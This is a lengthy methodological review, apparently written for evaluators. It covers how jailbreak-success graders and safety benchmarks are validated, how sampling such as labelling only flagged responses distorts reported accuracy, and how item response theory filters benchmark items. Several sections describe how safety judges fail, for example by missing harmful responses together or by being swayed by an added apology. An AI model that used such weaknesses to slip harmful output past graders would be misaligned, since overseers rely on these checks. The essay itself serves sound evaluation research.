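To separate shared error from shared difficulty, an evaluator can estimate each item's difficulty using models other than the two being compared. The evaluator then groups items of similar difficulty, calculates the agreement expected from the two models' accuracies within each group, and averages these expectations, weighted by group size. In the example with half the items easy and half decided by coin tosses, this raises expected agreement from 0.625 to 0.75. The adjusted κ is then 0, which is correct because the coin tosses are independent. If the two models instead agreed on 70% of the hard items, ordinary error consistency would be 0.60 and the adjusted κ would be 0.40.

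The difficulty estimate should exclude the two models being compared because their own failures make an item look harder. Including every model in the estimate can entirely remove the effect being measured. Suppose each of ten models passes half the items in a group, and exactly five models pass each item. Then 20 of the 45 pairs agree on any item, or 44%, compared with an expected 50%. The average κ is about −0.11, no matter how many mistakes particular models share. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026), which compares models' reasoning in different languages, treats its difficulty-adjusted result as a lower bound because the adjustment also removes part of the signal being tested.

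Hossain and colleagues measured difficulty with the open-weight judges and adjusted the correlations between frontier judges for it. The average correlation for pairs of frontier judges barely changed on RewardBench 2 (0.465 before and 0.467 after) and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on PKU-SafeRLHF. The RewardBench 2 result is weaker evidence of shared error than it looks, because the adjustment had little chance of working there. The errors of frontier and open-weight judges had a correlation of only 0.07 on that benchmark. Even an average of the five open-weight judges would have a correlation of roughly 0.12 with a frontier judge's errors, and controlling for it would normally lower 0.465 only to about 0.46. The items that a judge with 66% accuracy gets wrong are a poor guide to what is hard for one with 92% accuracy. A better test would measure difficulty with other frontier models of similar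 accuracy.

Such a reference can hide mistakes that all frontier models share. If they all learned the same wrong idea of what counts as harmful, the affected items would look difficult, and the adjustment would remove the error that a safety team wants to find. Difficulty estimated from people, as in Kohli's study, would leave that error visible. The adjusted value shows whether two models share more mistakes than comparable models do, which helps in deciding whether to replace one of them. To decide how far to trust a panel's unanimous verdict, a team needs the unadjusted correlation, measured against trusted labels, because a harmful response that every judge misses gets through regardless of why they missed it.

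## What happens to safety graders when the easy cases are removed

Trusted labels for safety graders usually come from people who read a sample of responses and mark the harmful ones. Developers who check their graders against these labels often report agreement of about 90% or more, but the figure depends heavily on how they chose the sample. In one recent study, agreement fell to the level of a coin toss when people labelled only the responses that a grader had already flagged as harmful.

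### How developers validated their graders

Many safety graders judge whether a jailbreak, a prompt written to get round a model's safety training, has succeeded. The oldest method searches the response for refusal phrases and counts the jailbreak as a success if it finds none. This method would agree with people almost perfectly on a set containing only flat refusals and full compliance. Its actual agreement with people on a validation set therefore gives a rough idea of how much of the set is made up of other kinds of response.

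The classifier introduced in *HarmBench* (2024) agreed with human labels on 93.2% of a validation set, compared with 69.9% for phrase matching. The percentages for two types of request imply 402 responses of one type and 200 of the other. Of these 602 responses, the classifier got 41 wrong and phrase matching got 181 wrong. Even if all 41 of the classifier's mistakes were among the 181 that phrase matching got wrong, it was right on 77% of those. Flat refusals therefore can't account for all of its agreement, although some of the 181 may be refusals in unusual words, which a person would find easy to label.

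The human labellers followed written criteria. For example, a vague or very short answer doesn't count as harmful, but a real answer with a warning attached does. The classifier's prompt includes the same criteria, which should help it in cases where people might disagree. Llama Guard, a general safety classifier, agreed with the labels only 66.9% of the time, less often than phrase matching did. Part of the reason may be that even a harmful response fails under these criteria if it doesn't do what the prompt asked.

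*JailbreakBench* (2024) compared six graders on 300 examples, including 100 harmless ones that resemble harmful ones. Phrase matching agreed with the labels 56% of the time, Llama Guard 72% and the HarmBench classifier 78.3%. Llama-3-70B, a general language model, became the benchmark's judge because it was comparable to GPT-4 in that role and its weights are public. An ordinary answer to a harmless question contains no refusal phrase, so phrase matching can mistake it for a jailbreak. The harmless examples could therefore account for up to 100 of phrase matching's 132 mistakes, so its 44% error rate doesn't mean that 44% of the examples were contested.

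The HarmBench classifier did better on other samples. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) found that the classifier's accuracy was 82% in one setting and 90% in another, with κ of 0.64 and 0.80. Those are the κ values expected at these accuracies when the labels split about evenly.

For StrongREJECT, another widely used grader, *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) selected 313 forbidden prompts that leading models refused and whose answers people could easily evaluate. A person with internet access could write a good answer to any of them within an hour. Selecting prompts this way makes the human labels more reliable, but high agreement on them may not carry over to vaguer requests.

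*Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) reports agreement separately for easy and contested cases. Three experts labelled 100 conversations and gave identical labels to 91 of them. The judge matched all 91 and agreed with the majority on seven of the other nine, for an overall accuracy of 98%. A judge that tossed a coin on the nine split cases would score 95 or 96% overall on average, and would match the majority on seven or more of the nine about 9% of the time. With so few split cases, a 95% confidence interval for the judge's accuracy on them runs from about 40% to 97%.

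A larger sample helps less than expected if it contains the usual mix of cases. *GuidedBench* (2025) had two experts label 700 cases drawn at random from 32,491. The experts agreed on 93.4% of them, and DeepSeek-v3 agreed with one expert on 97.1% and with the other on 94.9%. If the labels were binary, these figures imply that the experts agreed on 654 cases and that DeepSeek-v3 contradicted them on only five of those. On the other 46, it must have matched one expert and not the other. This supports using DeepSeek-v3 in place of a third person on this mix of cases, but it can't show whether the model was right on the 46, because the experts gave no agreed label for them.

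*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) found more agreement on whether a response was unsafe than on why. Nine people labelled 40 responses, and their inter-rater reliability was 0.88 on whether a response was unsafe, but only 0.54 on whether it legitimised harm and 0.63 on whether it enabled harm. People may have judged the same response unsafe for different reasons, or many of the 40 may have been obvious. A single person then labelled each of the remaining responses in the set of 859, so human agreement was not measured for about 95% of the set. The developers also used the set to choose the benchmark's graders, so the graders' agreement with human labels will probably be somewhat lower on new responses.

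### Graders on a set without refusals

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six graders on two labelled datasets. JailbreakQR has 400 responses from four models, including refusals. JailMeter-Eva excludes refusals and has 330 responses from GPT-4o mini, 73 of which count as successful jailbreaks. Five of the graders used the same underlying language model, so differences among them come mainly from their instructions and procedures. The sixth, the HarmBench classifier, was 88.3% accurate on JailbreakQR.

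JADES was the most accurate grader on both datasets. It divides a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. StrongREJECT came second. It first checks for a refusal, then rates how specific and convincing the response is. The table shows their results, including some figures reconstructed from the published percentages. Precision is the share of flagged responses that people also considered harmful.

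| Grader and dataset | Accuracy | Harmful responses caught | Harmless responses flagged | Precision | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JADES, with refusals | 92.3% | 90% | 5.8% | 95% | 0.84 |
| JADES, without refusals | 95.2% | 92% | 3.9% | 87% | 0.86 |
| StrongREJECT, with refusals | 89.5% | 88% | 9% | 92% | 0.79 |
| StrongREJECT, without refusals | 93.0% | 89% | 6% | 81% | 0.80 |

These two graders have lower precision on JailMeter-Eva because only 22% of its responses are harmful, compared with just over half in JailbreakQR, so false alarms make up a larger share of the responses they flag. Both caught a slightly larger share of harmful responses on JailMeter-Eva than on JailbreakQR and flagged a smaller share of harmless ones. Mu concludes from the lower precision that responses other than refusals are substantially harder to classify, but the figures for these two graders don't support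 that.

The grader built on JailbreakBench's prompt did much worse on JailMeter-Eva. Its accuracy was 85.5%, but a grader that called every response harmless would have reached 77.9%. The published figures imply that the JailbreakBench grader caught 55 of the 73 harmful responses and wrongly flagged 30 harmless ones, for a κ of about 0.60. This is far better than chance, but more than a third of the responses it flagged as successful jailbreaks were harmless.

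The two datasets differ in their models and jailbreaks as well as in their refusals, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing refusals. It does show that good graders can still agree closely with people when a dataset contains no refusals. Responses that are not refusals can also be easy to grade, such as those that drift off the subject or give general information that nobody would call dangerous.

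### Labelling only the flagged responses

*A Coin Flip for Safety*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reaches a much bleaker conclusion. The researchers collected responses from four open-weight models to HarmBench requests, posed directly and through four kinds of jailbreak. A version of StrongREJECT scored each response from 0 to 1. People labelled only responses that scored above 0.5, rating 6,642 responses from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and 3 or more counted as harmful.

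The preprint reports 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless responses, but gives their shares as 78% and 22%. The counts are probably right and the percentages swapped, since it also reports that responses become less common as the ratings rise from 1 to 5.

The researchers tested four judges on 2,746 responses, selected so that half were harmful for every combination of model and jailbreak. A judge that always gave the same verdict would be right half the time. The HarmBench judge was right on only 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to direct requests, and on 58% of Gemma-27B's. Adjusting the threshold for calling a response harmful would not have helped much. On Llama-3.1-8B's responses, the probability that JailJudge scored a random harmful response higher than a random harmless one (the area under the ROC curve) was between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the jailbreak, where 0.5 is chance.

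According to the abstract, judges often perform close to random chance, in "stark contrast" to the high agreement in earlier work. But earlier validation sets included responses that graders had called safe, and these make up most of the easy cases. Suppose a judge sees 10,000 responses, 500 of them harmful, and flags 450 of the harmful ones and 450 harmless ones. It is right about 95% of all the responses but only half of those it flags.

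| | Harmful | Harmless | Share judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 450 | 450 | 50% |
| Not flagged | 50 | 9,050 | 99.5% |
| All | 500 | 9,500 | 95% |

The judge is right 95% of the time overall but only 50% of the time on the responses it flagged. Only the first figure is comparable with a headline figure such as HarmBench's 93%. The researchers labelled only flagged responses because most attempts fail, and labelling all the failures would have used up the budget. Their method finds false alarms efficiently, but it can't measure a judge's overall accuracy. They could have measured that by including some unflagged responses in the sample.

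Selection has the same effect on the area under the ROC curve. Suppose the judge's scores can't separate the 450 flagged harmful responses from the 450 flagged harmless ones, so the area is 0.5, and suppose all the unflagged responses have lower scores. Comparing the flagged harmful responses with all 9,500 harmless ones then gives an area of about 0.98.

### What survives the objection

The selection necessarily lowers accuracy only for the judge that did the selecting. A second judge with the same error rates as the one in the table, but independent errors, would be right on about 93% of the 900 flagged responses. It would catch 405 of the 450 harmful ones and wrongly flag only about 21 of the harmless ones. Other judges would therefore score near chance only if they shared many of StrongREJECT's false alarms. If the second judge repeated 80% of those false alarms, its accuracy on the flagged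 responses would be 55%, although it could still be right 95% of the time overall. So the study is good evidence that safety judges share mistakes, but not that they generally perform at chance.

Precision also remains low. People considered only about 22% of the labelled flagged responses harmful, yet jailbreak researchers measure success by counting flagged responses. Different definitions of harm don't seem to explain the low precision, because the labellers counted an attempt to comply as harmful even if the instructions would not work, which should have raised the harmful share.

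A judge's low precision can change which jailbreak looks most effective. In one comparison, the method with the highest success rate had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision. That method makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, and only one has to succeed. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, the chance of at least one false alarm is 63% after 1,000 attempts and almost 100% after 10,000, so nearly every request can appear to have succeeded. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first. Multiplying by precision corrects for false alarms, but not for harmful responses that StrongREJECT missed, because nobody labelled those.

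The judges were sometimes wrong even when they agreed almost unanimously. The study measures consensus with a score that is 1 when all judges agree and 0 when they split evenly; a three-to-one split scores 0.19. For several HarmBench requests, the average score was close to 1 but most of the judges' verdicts were wrong. Averaging the judges' scores didn't produce a clear correlation with human ratings either. Selecting flagged responses makes shared false alarms look more common than they would be among all responses, so the results don't measure how often a consensus is wrong in general. But the selection can't have created the shared errors, and in practice evaluators would use a panel of judges to check this kind of flagged response.

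Judges' accuracy also varied between models and jailbreaks, which would be a problem for anyone comparing them. The exact differences are uncertain because the 2,746 responses are split across 20 combinations of model and jailbreak. Each combination has about 137 responses, so an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. The gap between 45% and 58% for the HarmBench judge is suggestive, but the researchers chose it as an example from many combinations.

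### Selecting requests by how well judges do

The same preprint proposes two new datasets, one selected to be easier for the judges and the other to be harder. ReliableBench, the easier one, keeps the 41 HarmBench requests on which the judges were most accurate. Average accuracy rises to 70%, from a baseline reported as 57% in one place and 53% in another. As the reverse of the flagged-response effect, the rise comes from removing responses the judges find hard, not from any improvement in the judges.

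Some of the improvement is probably luck. The study covers 100 requests, so the balanced set has an average of only about 27 responses per request. Even if all the requests were equally hard, choosing the 41 with the highest accuracy would raise average accuracy by roughly 5 to 9 percentage points, depending on how often the judges are wrong on the same responses. With all 6,642 labels, the gain would be about 3 to 6 points. Accuracy on new responses to the 41 requests would be a fairer measure.

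ReliableBench could still be useful for comparing jailbreaks, because grading mistakes would distort its results less. But it covers only the harms that current judges recognise well. A model that gives subtly harmful answers to the 59 requests it leaves out would look safer than it is.

JudgeStressTest keeps 971 responses that at most one of the four judges got right. Some responses would meet this criterion by chance. If four judges tossed coins, about 31% of the 2,746 responses, or 858, would qualify. To check whether the responses were really hard, JudgeStressTest tested one judge at a time on responses that the other three got wrong. Judges with overall accuracies of 54%, 59% and 51% fell to 17%, 30% and 23%. Independent coin tossers would have stayed at 50%, so the judges clearly tend to get the same responses wrong.

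The researchers interpret this as difficulty that affects all the judges, but a shared habit of saying "harmful" could also explain it. Suppose every judge independently calls 80% of responses harmful, regardless of content. Each is right half the time on a balanced set. When three judges are wrong together, the response is almost certainly harmless, and the fourth judge is right only 21% of the time. When exactly one of the other three is right, the fourth is right 32% of the time. The researchers found 34% to 45% in that case, slightly more than the habit alone would produce. Reporting each judge's accuracy on harmful and harmless responses separately would help distinguish the two explanations. A stricter threshold might fix a shared habit, but shared difficulty would require better judges.

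### Apologies and other superficial cues

A grader can match human labels by relying on a feature that usually accompanies safe responses. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, give the example of a dataset in which 80% of the safe responses contain an apology. Suppose half of all responses are safe and no harmful response contains an apology. A grader that labels a response safe only if it contains an apology agrees with people 90% of the time, with a κ of 0.80. If the responses with apologies are removed, five in six of those left are harmful, and the grader labels every one harmful. It agrees with people on 83% of these responses, but κ falls to 0.

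Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested 11 language models as judges on 2,303 pairs of responses to 576 safety prompts, on subjects such as misinformation and self-harm. In one test, they paired each response with a copy that began with an apology for not being able to answer. The rest of the text was identical, so the correct verdict was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the copy with the apology more often than the original, by 97 percentage points. The gap was 83 points for GPT-4o and 67 for Claude 3 Haiku. Command R Plus was almost unaffected, preferring the original by 2 points, and Command R preferred the original by 49.

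Adding an apology to one response swayed the judges much less when the two responses came from different models. GPT-4 Turbo shifted the most, with its preference for the model with the apologies rising by 15 percentage points. The order of the responses mattered more than an apology in this second test, shifting Claude 3 Haiku's preferences by 29 points. The smaller effect of apologies here suggests that they influence judges most when two responses are otherwise equally safe, and that a validation set full of obvious differences would make this weakness look minor.

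Agreement with people did not reliably predict which judges resisted such cues. Panels of judges agreed better with people and resisted the cues better than single judges, but even the best panels remained sensitive to them. The judges in the study date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact figures may not apply to current models. *Know Thy Judge*, a study of commonly used safety judges, also found that changes in a response's style could affect their results.

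Random variation in the grader's output also matters most for contested cases. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, examined aisev, an evaluation tool from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The tool did not set its grader's temperature, which controls how random a language model's output is, so the provider's default of 1.0 applied. The grader's verdicts on responses near the boundary between pass and fail changed between identical runs. If a grader calls a borderline response harmful 70% of the time, two runs agree on it only 58% of the time. The same grader may never change its verdict on a flat refusal, so repeating a test made up mostly of refusals would make it look very consistent.

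### Violence and regulated advice

Judges may also agree less about some categories of harm than about others. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) compared six language models as judges of GPT-4o mini's responses to two sets of requests. One set had 300 requests for advice in regulated fields such as finance or for automated decisions about people, and the other had 56 requests related to violence, self-harm, crime and similar subjects. The paper measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, which has the same form as kappa and works for any number of graders.

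| Criterion, responses in English | Advice: overlap | Advice: α | Violence: overlap | Violence: α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the response safe? | 73.8% | −0.04 | 92.0% | 0.60 |
| Does the model refuse? | 99.8% | 0.40 | 95.5% | 0.90 |
| Does it give warnings? | 82.2% | 0.13 | 80.6% | 0.52 |

The judges agreed on whether the advice was safe no more often than they would by chance. Vishnubhotla and colleagues attribute the combination of high overlap and low α to lopsided labels. This fits the question about refusals, since GPT-4o mini almost never refused to give advice, but it doesn't explain the gap between advice and violence in the safety row. If overlap is the average agreement over pairs of judges, the figures imply that about 15% of the judges' verdicts were "unsafe" on advice and 11% on violence, so the labels are about equally lopsided in both categories.

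The difference probably comes from which judges gave the "unsafe" verdicts. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice at all. If it had done so for 79% of the responses and the other five judges had rated everything safe, the average overlap would have been the observed 73.8%. The near-zero α could therefore come mostly from one judge with a stricter rule. An evaluator should decide whether a confident credit-score estimate with no disclaimer counts as unsafe and tell all the judges, because majority voting would only discard the stricter judge's verdicts.

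Better instructions may not be enough. In a manual check of responses in English and Hindi, Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash was better at detecting appropriate content than missing content. It labeled one Hindi translation unsafe for lacking a warning but the English original safe. Violent instructions are usually visible in the text, whereas the danger in financial or medical advice may lie in a missing warning.

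The higher agreement on violence may also come partly from easy cases. GPT-4o mini mostly refused those requests or gave standard disclaimers, and the figures for the refusal question are consistent with a refusal rate of about two thirds. The study doesn't show whether the judges would agree as well on partial answers about violence. It also has no human labels, so it measures only whether the judges agree with one another.

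## Finding and removing uninformative items

Evaluators can also filter items instead of responses, by dropping prompts that don't help tell models apart. They calculate a statistic for each column of the response matrix, a table with a row for each model and a column for each item. The simplest statistic uses only the share of models that pass an item. More complex ones also consider which models pass it, and this helps distinguish easy items from broken ones.

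### Outcome variance

If a share p of the models pass an item, the variance of its outcomes is p(1 − p). This is 0 when every model passes or every model fails, and is highest, at 0.25, when half pass. An evaluator picks a cut-off and drops the items whose variance is at or below it.

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) used a variance cut-off of 0.01 on six safety benchmarks, with 29 to 82 models on each. If one model out of 77 fails an item, the item's variance is about 0.013, so the cut-off removed only items on which every model had the same outcome. With 99 or more models, it would also remove items that a single model fails. A rule stated as a number of models, such as "at least two models must fail", would be easier to interpret.

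In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), some of them at the UK AI Security Institute, ran 192 models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items. They removed unanswered items and constant items, on which every model scored the same. This left 5,067, so at most 3.6% of the items were constant. Constant items were rare because the models varied widely, from ones with a billion parameters to current commercial ones. For some analyses the researchers used only 134 of the models, and 12 more items became constant.

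An item can have high variance and still be uninformative. An item with completely random verdicts would split the models about evenly, so it would pass any variance cut-off. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a text-similarity program to score answers on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. When they queried the same models again, a median of 25% of the TruthfulQA verdicts changed, compared with 2.8% on Do-Not-Answer, a set of harmful requests scored by a classifier.

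### Correlation with the rest of the score

To find items whose outcomes vary at random, an evaluator can correlate the models' outcomes on each item with their scores on all the other items. The correlation is positive if safer models tend to pass the item and near zero if the outcomes are random.

An item's correlation with the total score should be computed with that item left out of the total. If 100 items are unrelated to one another and have equal variance, each still has a correlation of 0.1 with the total, because the total includes it. Overlap inflates the correlation between a short benchmark and the full one in the same way, and a single item is a short benchmark of length one.

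The maximum possible correlation is also lower for easy items. Suppose the models' scores follow a normal distribution, and every model above some score passes an item while every model below it fails. If half the models pass, the correlation is 0.80. If 99% pass, it is only 0.27. An evaluator who dropped every item with a correlation below 0.3 would therefore drop the easier item, even though it separates the models perfectly. The tetrachoric correlation avoids this limit by assuming that each pass or fail comes from an underlying continuous score and estimating how strongly those scores correlate between two items. But for an item that only one or two models fail, the estimate depends almost entirely on those models.

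### The two-parameter model

In the two-parameter item response model, an AI model of ability θ passes an item of difficulty b and discrimination a with probability P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ is the logistic function. The item's information is a²P(1 − P), so at equal discrimination it depends only on P. P(1 − P) is 0.25 when P is 0.5 and 0.0099 when P is 0.99, so an item that a model passes 99% of the time has about 1/25 of the information of one that it passes half the time.

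The standard error of an ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information. If every item has discrimination a = 1, a hundred items that a model passes half the time give a standard error of 0.2, while a hundred that it passes 99% of the time give a standard error of 1. Information also increases with the square of discrimination, so an item with a = 5 and a 99% pass rate provides about as much information as one with a = 1 and a 50% pass rate. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that discrimination varied by about a factor of ten within every benchmark. Filtering by pass rate alone could therefore remove some useful items.

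Fitting this model does not fix a saturated benchmark. On Anthropic Red Team, a set of 1,000 adversarial prompts written by people, Spagliardi and colleagues found that 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95. Their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06, which they present as a finer ranking of the safest models. Much of this spread comes from the scale. Suppose all 1,000 items are identical, with a = 1 and b = 0. A model that fails two items has an ability of about 6.2, and one that fails a single item has an ability of about 6.9. Their order depends on one response, and the gap of 0.7 is no larger than either standard error (about 0.7 and 1.0).

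### Telling broken items from easy ones

If one ability determines all the outcomes, and a higher ability never lowers the chance of passing, no two items should be negatively correlated. A clearly negative correlation suggests that something is wrong, such as an incorrect answer key. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) applied this reasoning to nine benchmarks. They ranked items by their average tetrachoric correlation with the others and had people with relevant expertise check the 50 most suspicious items in each benchmark. In the benchmark with the highest rate, 84% of these items were flawed.

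One of the nine was AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark based on regulations and company policies. To test for negative stereotyping, one prompt written in heavy slang asked for a graphic-novel character who was a scheming "South Asian bird tech entrepreneur". Models that didn't understand that "bird" meant a woman wrote stories about birds and did better than models that understood the request. The pass rate alone would not reveal that models can do better on an item like this by misunderstanding it.

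The 84% should be compared with the share of flawed items in a random sample. Human reviewers found about 30% of the first 100 questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to be flawed, nearly all because of the automatic grading. For example, the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". Truong and colleagues found that their method worked better with more models from more developers. They recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, but their AIR-Bench data came from only 41 models.

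*Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue, 2026) compares many such statistics on benchmarks with lists of known flawed items. It also proposes the signed isotonic R², which measures the share of variance in one item that an increasing function of another item can explain. The coefficient's sign gives the direction of the association between the two items. The table gives the probability that each statistic ranks a randomly chosen flawed item as more suspicious than a randomly chosen sound one, where 0.5 is chance.

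| Statistic | School mathematics (MMLU) | GSM8K | Five MMLU subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed isotonic R², averaged over other items | 0.908 | 0.873 | 0.861 |
| Ordinary correlation, averaged over other items | 0.889 | 0.872 | 0.865 |
| Correlation with the rest of the score | 0.789 | 0.870 | 0.871 |
| Discrimination (a) | 0.711 | 0.873 | 0.837 |
| Difficulty (b) | 0.670 | 0.746 | 0.761 |

Difficulty was the weakest guide to broken items on all three benchmarks, so removing the hardest or easiest items does not mainly remove broken ones. The new coefficient has little advantage over an ordinary average correlation. As the paper defines it, the coefficient for two pass/fail items is 0 when their association is negative, because a rising function then explains nothing. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it therefore can't distinguish an item with a reversed answer key from a random one.

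The comparison also favours statistics based on correlation, because some of the labels for flawed items come from Truong and colleagues, who used such statistics to decide which items to check. So flaws that don't affect correlations were less likely to be labelled.

The correlations are all undefined for an item that every model passes. An item whose grader accepts any response is broken, but it produces the same outcomes as an easy item. Truong and colleagues suggest having a language model first review the questions, the reference answers and some responses, with people checking its judgments. On a safety benchmark, reading a sample of the responses to items that every model passes or every model fails would serve the same purpose.

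### How much of a safety benchmark is needed

Three studies from 2026 applied these methods to safety benchmarks. Stewart and colleagues audited HELM Safety and found mean pass rates between 0.92 and 0.94 on three sets of harmful requests: Anthropic Red Team, SimpleSafetyTests and the harmful part of XSTest. HarmBench had a mean of 0.67 and was the only one of the four with enough variation for them to model individual items.

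A saturated benchmark may still separate a few weak models from the rest. The mean pass rate on Anthropic Red Team is 0.93, and Spagliardi and colleagues found 67 models above 0.95. If those 67 averaged 0.98, the other ten would have to average about 0.6 to produce that mean. The two figures come from studies with slightly different pools of models, so this is only an illustration.

Spagliardi and colleagues tested how few items would reproduce the full ranking. They repeatedly set aside ten models, fitted the item response model to the others, and ranked the ten using a subset of items. In adaptive testing, the subset differs between models. The procedure gives a model the item that is most informative at its current estimated ability, updates the estimate, and repeats. They also tested fixed subsets, including one made up of the items with the highest entropy, a measure of how evenly the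 models split. Entropy and variance put pass/fail items in the same order, so this subset also tests filtering by variance, the simplest filter.

The table shows the average Spearman correlation with the full ranking at the point where adaptive testing first reached 0.90, except on SafetyBench, where it never did. The "overlap alone" column is √(n/N), the correlation to expect if the models don't really differ and the subset is random.

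| Benchmark | Items used | Overlap alone | Random items | Highest variance | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 6 of 5,694 | 0.03 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| HarmBench | 17 of 400 | 0.21 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 20 of 100 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 51 of 1,000 | 0.23 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| WMDP (biology knowledge relevant to weapons) | 78 of 1,273 | 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
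| SafetyBench (multiple choice) | over 3,000 of 11,435 | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.82 |

Overlap can't explain the AIR-Bench result, because six items are a tiny part of its 5,694. It could explain much more of the SimpleSafetyTests result. For selected items, the subset's share of the total outcome variance should replace n/N. With a mean pass rate of 0.93, models fail an average of seven of the 100 items. If three quarters of those failures fall on the 20 selected items, those items account for about 69% of the variance, and overlap alone would give a correlation of 0.83. The reported 0.91 and 0.92 are not far above that. A correlation between the 20 items and the other 80 would be better evidence.

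Selecting items by variance, the simplest filter, matched adaptive testing on HarmBench, SimpleSafetyTests and Anthropic Red Team. The last two are saturated, so the main task there is probably to avoid items that nearly every model passes, and variance is enough for that. Adaptive testing was clearly better on AIR-Bench and WMDP, where a few items had much higher discrimination than the rest. Even on AIR-Bench, random selection matched adaptive testing at about 50 items, so a team that can run 50 prompts doesn't need an item response model to reproduce the ranking.

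On HarmBench, 17 random items did as well as any selection by item response theory. This seems to be because the models' pass rates vary widely, so most comparisons between models are easy and almost any set of items gets them right. Spagliardi and colleagues instead suggest that the reason is low variance between models, but 17 random items would be too noisy to rank similar models. With a mean pass rate of 0.67, a correlation of 0.92 would require the models' pass rates to have a standard deviation of roughly 20 percentage points.

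The same 17 items would be poor at separating models with similar scores. Nineteen models scored between 0.95 and 1.00 on HarmBench. If one model fails 1% of items and another fails 3%, and failures are independent, there is about a 50% chance that both pass all 17 and tie.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured how well a short test predicts both the full score and the ranking. They built a 25-item test for each of three groups of benchmarks and evaluated these tests on models they had not used to select the items.

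| 25-item test | Typical error, selected items | Typical error, random items | Rank correlation, selected | Rank correlation, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Each group contains between 720 and 2,728 items, so overlap alone would make a random 25 items correlate with the full group at only about 0.1 to 0.2. Overlap therefore explains little of these results, although it would produce a higher correlation for selected items. Random items already recover most of the ranking for refusal strictness and contextual harm. Selecting items improves the correlation by only 0.04 for refusal strictness and 0.02 for contextual harm, but helps much more for truthfulness.

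Ten adaptively chosen items predicted the HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard scores with 18–34% less error than ten random ones. With 50 items, random selection was as good or better on five of the eight benchmarks. Adaptive selection does use 97–99% fewer prompts, as the paper reports, but a random sample of 50 would also eliminate most of the prompts.

### Items that look better than they are

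An item's discrimination is an estimate, and the highest estimates are partly due to chance. To measure this effect, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and fitted the item response model to each. They then chose the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half and checked how much of their discrimination remained in the other.

| Benchmark | Discrimination retained, no regularisation | Discrimination retained, with regularisation |
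|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 28% | 68% |
| HarmBench | 38% | 76% |

The loss is severe without regularisation because some items happen to divide a small group of models perfectly. The best-fitting curve for such an item is a vertical step, so the estimate of its discrimination, a, grows without limit. Regularisation adds a prior distribution that pulls extreme estimates towards ordinary values. Since information depends on a², retaining 28% of the discrimination retains about 8% of the information, and retaining 68% retains about 46%, if nothing else changes.

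The regularised figures are also somewhat inflated, because the same prior pulls the estimates from both halves towards the same values. This would make the estimates more alike even if the data contained no information about discrimination. A very strong prior would give every item the same discrimination in both halves, and retention would be 100%. Regularisation is still worthwhile, but a better test of a short benchmark is how well it predicts the scores of models not used to build it.

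Spagliardi and colleagues warn that difficulty and discrimination are specific to the models in the study, so even accurate estimates go out of date. Truong and colleagues recommend updating the pool of models every quarter. For a short safety test, this means running some new models on the full benchmark, refitting the item parameters and replacing items that have become uninformative. Evaluators should also save the items they drop, in case a later model fails them.

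### Filtering lowers agreement between models

Keeping the items with the highest variance is the same as keeping the items on which models disagree most. If M models attempt an item and a share p pass, the share of pairs with different outcomes is

2p(1 − p) × M/(M − 1)

which is proportional to the variance. Any filter based on variance will therefore lower the average agreement between the models that it was based on.

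Suppose 81 models of equal accuracy attempt 1,000 items. One model fails each of 900 items, and the models split 41 to 40 on each of the other 100. On average, two models agree on 92.7% of outcomes. Removing the 900 lopsided items lowers average agreement to 49.4%. Error consistency, the version of kappa for passes and failures, falls from about 0.36 to −0.01. The models haven't changed, and neither result shows whether particular models share weaknesses.

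This resembles the problem with labelling only the responses a grader had flagged, where the selection determined part of the result. One remedy is to choose the items using one group of models and measure agreement in another. Agreement will usually still be lower than on the full benchmark because the items are harder, but the items are no longer selected for disagreement among the models being compared.

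### Evidence lost with the constant items

A short test can recover a ranking well but still measure absolute safety poorly. The 25-item tests typically missed the full score by 4 to 7 percentage points, which is too imprecise for an evaluator who needs to know whether a model fails 1% or 5% of harmful requests.

Removing constant items also makes it harder to notice when a model gets worse. Suppose every existing model passes 700 of the 1,000 items in a benchmark, and a developer removes those 700. Later, fine-tuning causes a new model to fail 2% of them. The full benchmark would show about 14 new failures that the shortened one would miss. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues propose using short tests to monitor fine-tuning and minor updates, which could cause this kind of regression.

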